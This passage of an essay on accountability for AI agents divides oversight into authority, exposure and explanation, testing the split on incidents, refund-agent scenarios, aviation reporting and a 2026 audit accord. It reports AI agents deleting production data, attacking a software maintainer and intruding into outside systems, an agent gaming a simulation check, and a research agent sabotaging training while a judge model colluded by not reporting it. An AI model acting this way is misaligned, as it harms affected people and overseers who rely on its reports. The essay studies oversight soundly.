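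The rule affects these results. As with the shoe shop's refunds, exposure can hardly ever be missing, but it counts as misplaced whenever the loss falls on an outsider without control or information. Exposure therefore looks better when only missing elements are counted and worse on the wider count. A safer conclusion is that the elements fail in different ways. Explanation tends to be absent at first and turn up later, whereas a loss that falls on an outsider usually stays there. LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI would not change who bears the loss, because it does not seek damages.

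Authority counts as missing less often than explanation because the rule requires only that somebody could have stopped the agent. A stricter rule, close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, would also require that person to know in time that the agent needed stopping. Under that rule, authority was probably missing at the time of the harm in at least six incidents (Replit, PocketOS, matplotlib, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Meta). It would then be missing more often than explanation, so the choice of rule for authority affects the ranking more than any single score does. In the last three incidents, authority and explanation failed for the same reason, because the companies that could have halted their agents did not know what those agents were doing.

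### Incidents that never become public

An incident enters the sample only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI agent and makes it public. Each of these steps is harder when nobody can explain what happened.

Suppose there are 100 incidents, and somebody can explain half of them. If half of the explained incidents become public but only a tenth of the unexplained ones do, the public sees 25 explained incidents and 5 unexplained ones. Explanation then appears to be missing in 17 per cent of incidents, when the true share is 50 per cent. These proportions are invented, but for ordinary losses, public records probably do understate how often explanation is missing, because an unexplained gap in a company's accounts will rarely reach a database of AI incidents.

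Some factors, however, make unexplained incidents more likely to become public. A mysterious agent that attacks a stranger makes a better story than a bug an engineer found and fixed, and Shambaugh wrote a series of posts about his case. Companies also keep well-understood failures to themselves. Amazon knew the cause of its December outage and might never have discussed it publicly if employees had not spoken to a newspaper.

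The ten incidents are also not independent, so a sample from a different period could have produced a different ranking. Five became public within three weeks in July and August 2026, partly because one disclosure led to others. Irregular's test environments feature in two, and Anthropic's models in three.

The databases also introduce errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) includes a machine-written summary that describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, though Amazon maintains that the settings allowed them. The OECD entry on PocketOS reports that the agent destroyed all the backups, although Railway later recovered the data. Sometimes it isn't even clear that an agent acted. In a later statement on outages in its online shop, Amazon acknowledged that one recent incident had involved AI tools but said the cause was unrelated to AI. That incident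 cannot be scored without more detail on what the tools did.

Anthropic's review avoids part of the selection problem because the company searched its test records instead of waiting for complaints. It found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure applies only to cyber tests of Anthropic's own models, and the search could have missed some cases. But the figure is the only one here with a known total, and no victim had brought any of the three incidents behind it to light.

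## Does the split help those who oversee AI agents?

Distinguishing authority, exposure and explanation helps an overseer only if it changes what she does. The case for the distinction assumes that each element can fail while the other two hold, that each failure needs a different remedy, and that an overseer can tell which element has failed while there is still time to act. If all three assumptions are true, she should do better by asking about each element separately than by asking who is responsible.

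### How well the premises hold up

The refund cases satisfy the first premise by design, since each removes one element and keeps the others. Real incidents separate the elements less cleanly. Among the ten scored incidents, exposure failed on its own at PocketOS. Authority failed in two incidents and explanation in four, but always together with exposure. This pattern is partly due to the scoring rule, which readily counts exposure as misplaced. The drunken seaman who flooded the dock is a clearer example of explanation failing alone, since the government both commanded him and paid for the damage. The premise is true, but an overseer who finds one element failing should expect to find another.

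The second premise has better support, because each of these remedies addresses one element and leaves the others unchanged. Railway's 48-hour delay lets customers reverse a deletion, but it did not compensate the car rental firms. An insurance policy without an AI exclusion would compensate the housing cooperative, but the cooperative still would not know why the agent chose the wrong company. After the Tempe crash, a thorough explanation did not change who was punished.

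The third premise is the weakest. Before an agent starts work, an overseer can check authority in its settings and exposure in the contracts and insurance policies. She can test explanation with a drill, asking for an account of one of yesterday's refunds. All of this gets harder once the agent is running. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that another automated decision costs very little, while properly examining a disputed one still takes a person's time. As the volume grows, a reviewer can be left with only formal authority. The essay's example is the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

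The essay proposes asking which safeguards would keep up if use of a system grew a hundredfold. A payment cap would still work, but a reviewer who reads every refund would fall behind. The scores for the ten incidents relied on reports that mostly came out after the harm, and several remained unclear. The split is therefore more useful for inspecting a system before launch than for warning of harm.

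### Inspecting the refund agent on Friday

Suppose an overseer inspects the shoe shop's refund agent on Friday afternoon, a few hours before the parcel feed fails. Using an ordinary checklist, the overseer would check whether the agent has a stop button, a log and a named person in charge. The three questions are about who holds each of these and who pays.

| Arrangement | What the checklist finds | What the three questions add | Change before the weekend |
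|---|---|---|---|
| The owner holds all three elements | Button, log and named person | Nobody can press the button while her phone is off | A daily cap |
| Only the supplier can suspend the agent | A button | It belongs to a company that loses nothing | A switch for the manager, or a supplier who shares the loss |
| A salaried manager runs the agent | Button, log and named person | The loss falls on an owner who never sees the screen | The owner sets the limits and gets a daily total |
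| The supplier keeps the trace secret | A log | The manager owes the bank a report but cannot read the log | A contractual right to copies |

If the agent paid out 40,000 euros between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, it lost an average of about 635 euros an hour. At that rate, a deputy who checked at noon on Saturday would have limited the loss to about 11,400 euros. A daily cap of 1,000 euros would have limited it to 4,000 euros, because the payments fell across four calendar days.

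A competent overseer might well have set that cap without knowing about the split. The questions help more in the other three rows, where the control exists but the wrong party has it. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers who ask these questions find more faults. An easy test would be to give two groups of managers the same contracts and settings with planted faults, and give only one group the three questions.

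### Is it just Bovens again?

The split adds authority to Bovens's definition of accountability, which already includes a duty to explain and the possibility of consequences. A critic could call this a relabelling with one word added, but the addition matters for the manager who could not suspend the agent because only the supplier could. She reports to the bank, which can question her and cut her credit, so she is fully accountable by Bovens's definition even though she could not have stopped a single refund.

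Writers on AI accountability seldom discuss this mismatch. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) sorted 563 passages from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals under 20 conditions that undermine accountability. Only six passages, the fewest for any condition, concerned "nominal responsibility", which means having formal responsibility without the authority to intervene. They list it among the conditions missing from earlier accounts of barriers to accountability, such as Nissenbaum's. The count reflects what people wrote and talked about, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs.

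The critic is right that the split is not new. Koppell's 2005 scheme already included controllability alongside transparency and liability. The remaining claim is that, in practice, an overseer who checks only for explanation and consequences will miss people in the manager's position.

### When one failure causes another

A different objection is that the elements depend on one another too much to treat separately. If the shoe shop kept no log of its calendar agent's actions, the courier firm might be unable to prove that the agent deleted its bookings, and the shop would then pay nothing. Suppose the firm has an 80 per cent chance of winning its 6,000-euro claim with a log and a 20 per cent chance without one. Keeping no log would cut the shop's expected liability from 4,800 euros to 1,200, so a shop that thought only about lawsuits would have a reason not to keep one.

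Authority also depends on information, because someone who doesn't know what an agent is doing has little reason to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues identified eight such links among their broader categories. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder to supervise in real time. They kept a link only if at least three passages described one condition as causing or strengthening another. The links therefore reflect what experts believe, and nobody has measured their strength.

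The objection counts against checking the three separately, as if they were unrelated, but the distinction is still useful. Doctors distinguish heart failure from kidney failure even though one can cause the other. The distinction also helps with deciding what to fix first. A log is often the best place to start, since claims and timely intervention both rely on it. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, authority has to come first, because even a perfect record can't reverse them.

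Lawmakers can make use of this dependence. Under the EU's product liability rules, a maker that withholds its records is more likely to have to pay damages. *Delegation Rights* proposes a similar exchange for access to online platforms. A platform would have to admit a user's agent if it met verifiable standards, including being open to audit by others, and could refuse it otherwise. In the paper's economic model, protecting every agent would give providers too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm agents cause falls on the platform and its other users. The paper's simulations illustrate this effect but do not estimate its size on any real platform.

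### Fault, repair and the right to object

The split leaves out fault. Two managers may have the same power to stop an agent, the same stake in the outcome and the same log of its actions, even though one ignored three warnings and the other received none. An employer deciding whether to discipline them needs something like Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame, which depend on what each manager could have foreseen and done.

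The split is also of little help with repair, because the power to stop an agent differs from the power to undo its work. PocketOS could not recover its own data, but Railway later did. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that OpenAI's agents had entered, but only OpenAI could have stopped the tests. An overseer who asked only the three questions might never find out who can restore lost data.

The most serious omission concerns the people an agent affects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about AI agents and related controls, and records which safeguards a reader could find in each. Of these documents, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

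| Safeguard | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

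The only clear case in the last row came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, which did not describe a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a company can record everything its agent does and still give nobody a way to question or correct it.

One person did the main coding, and no second coder checked it. The sample favoured technically detailed documents, and a paper on how an agent edits code need not describe a complaints procedure. Companies may also have unpublished safeguards. But affected outsiders have only the public information, so its gaps matter to them even if the company has better internal controls.

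A customer who really did return her shoes may find her refund stalled because the agent has emptied the account. The split identifies her as exposed, but it does not cover whether she can learn that an agent was involved, get a person to look at her case or have the outcome changed. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that affected people can quote, which would let her complain without seeing the agent's internal log.

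Even if the split counts the right to demand an answer as part of explanation, it covers only half the problem, because a company can explain a decision thoroughly and still refuse to change it. An overseer should therefore also ask who can repair the damage and how an affected person can object. Shi and DiFranzo's own list of seven stages, which runs from permission to contestation, covers what a company can repair or compensate but has no stage for who bears any remaining loss.

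### An agent with nothing to lose

Nguyen and colleagues checked the case of the OpenClaw agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, Shambaugh, for their 20 conditions and found 17. They argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort" unless the arrangements themselves change. This argument is most convincing for the AI system, which cannot experience punishment however well anyone designs it. They acknowledge that most of their other conditions can be changed. For example, if operators had been required to register their agents, Shambaugh would have known whom to question.

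Their list is more thorough than the three-way split, but a test that finds 17 problems out of 20 gives little guidance on which to fix first. The number may also be high because they chose OpenClaw, which they describe as the most autonomous agent system with public documentation.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) starts from the premise that an AI agent has nothing to lose, which also weakened the comparison with employees. Its main example is an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic, but this would hide evidence of a real problem. A scientist tempted to do the same would have to consider the risk to her career.

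He separates four things that people often confuse. Alignment acts on the model's behaviour, and accountability acts on people. Liability acts on the company that deploys or sells the system, while what he calls structural trust comes from the operating setup, such as limited permissions and reversible actions. He insists that deciding who pays after a failure is separate from stopping an action beforehand. Overseers therefore need controls in place before the agent acts, however much the company stands to lose.

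DeBardeleben favours preventing the process that proposes an action from being its only reviewer. One model might draft a change to the simulation and another, with different information, criticise it. Sensitive changes would then wait for separate approval. A second model may not be independent, though. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report this because it shared the objection.

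He anticipates the complaint that he has only renamed ordinary operational safety. He answers that ordinary controls serve a new purpose here, because they apply the company's responsibility just before an action. He also rejects giving AI systems something to lose, because a system that wanted to preserve its position might hide its defects or resist being switched off.

### Should one person hold all three?

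In the first version of the refund weekend, one manager held all three elements and fixed the problem on Monday. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) give reasons to doubt that every agent needs someone like her. They asked why so many organisations, such as large companies and charities, survive even though their decision-makers bear little of the financial risk.

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result, with rewards or penalties for those involved. The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out, and they call these two steps decision management. Approval and monitoring make up decision control. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that an organisation can separate decision-making from financial risk if it also separates management from control, so that nobody has exclusive charge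 of both for the same decision.

Separation lets a company choose its managers for their skill instead of their wealth, and lets its owners spread their money across many companies. It also prevents excessive caution. Suppose the refund agent saves the shop 10,000 euros a year but has a 2 per cent chance of losing 40,000. The expected loss is 800 euros, so the shop gains 9,200 a year on average. But a salaried manager who had to cover the 40,000 herself would receive none of the savings, so her safest choice would be to switch the agent off.

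Combining the roles works better in what Fama and Jensen call noncomplex organisations, where one or a few people have the detailed knowledge needed for decisions. The shoe shop is noncomplex because its owner understands the refunds and can set the limits herself. OpenAI was complex in July 2026, because one team knew about the agents' message board while other teams handled the security incident without knowing about it.

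Their argument relies on competition, since forms of organisation that survive it presumably keep these problems under control at a bearable cost. It applies to separating decisions from risk in private organisations built on voluntary contracts, where shareholders accept risk in return for profit. Hugging Face made no such bargain with OpenAI, so the argument does not justify leaving the cost of the clean-up with Hugging Face.

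### What pilots get for admitting mistakes

A 1974 aviation accident is another reason to limit the exposure of the person who has to explain. That December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

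Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation by another route, it generally waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

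American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including its conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports. The Board can therefore reach a conclusion about the cause without deciding anyone's claim for money.

Neither rule removes all the consequences of mistakes. Airlines still compensate victims' families, and pilots are on the aircraft, so they have a strong reason to want dangerous mistakes corrected. The reporting scheme waives one penalty in return for information. People have filed around two million reports, which shows that they use the scheme but doesn't prove that it made flying safer, since aircraft, training and traffic control also improved over the same decades.

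The comparison between pilots and people who oversee AI agents has a weak point. Unlike a pilot, an employee who supervises a payment agent is not risking her life, and the money usually belongs to someone else. Protecting her from blame would therefore remove more of her reason to be careful than protecting a pilot does.

### Senior bankers with written responsibilities

Britain moved in the other direction after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve the managers. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban her if they prove that she did not take the steps reasonably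 expected of someone in her position. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have required managers to prove they had acted properly.

One case closely resembles overseeing an agent bought from a supplier. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready.

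In the regulator's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their supervisor. Banks came under the regime at the same time, so there was no comparable group without it. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could reflect better conduct or cautious enforcement.

The British and American systems both tend to spare a person who made an honest mistake, and both leave most of the financial loss with the company. The British regime also penalizes managers who neglect what they control, while the American scheme offers relief to people who speak up.

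### Named owners for agents

A company could combine the two by naming an owner for each agent. The owner would need the power to suspend the agent and change its limits, as well as access to its trace. She would answer for whether she took reasonable care, while the company paid for the losses. She should also be able to report a near miss to someone who does not decide her pay, without being penalized for an honest mistake.

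An owner who cannot suspend her agents has only the nominal responsibility that Nguyen and colleagues describe, and the register of owners is mainly a list of whom to blame. Her responsibility can also become nominal if she has too many agents. If a company has 3,000 agents and ten owners, each owner has 300. Spending five minutes a week on each agent would take her 25 hours, which few people could fit around another job. The company could name more owners, retire some agents, or reserve individual attention for agents that can move money or delete data.

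Registers also go out of date when people change jobs, and an agent can keep running with the access of someone who left months ago. One remedy is to make an agent's permissions expire unless its current owner renews them.

### Outside audits of six AI companies

Named owners work inside a company, and the people they answer to may share its interests. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with President Trump to add outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor the models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. One aim is to stop models from hacking into other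 systems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the boards is softer, as each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

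The design resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control, because the people who build and test models would no longer be the only ones judging that work. It mainly strengthens explanation. An auditor who sampled Anthropic's test records in May might have found the April intrusions that nobody noticed until July. As reported, the accord does not give auditors the power to stop a test, so authority stays with the companies. It also does not shift costs like Hugging Face's to the company whose agents caused them.

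How much auditors can explain will depend on their access, as it did for METR at OpenAI. An auditor also has to consider who hired it and who can replace it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that internal auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they check. External auditors need the same protection, although the board is still part of the company they audit.

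*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's task force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Aviation's experience suggests that the companies need to know whether they risk punishment for an incident or for hiding it. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only because it chose to search its own records. If it had expected a penalty for whatever it found, it would have had a reason not to search.
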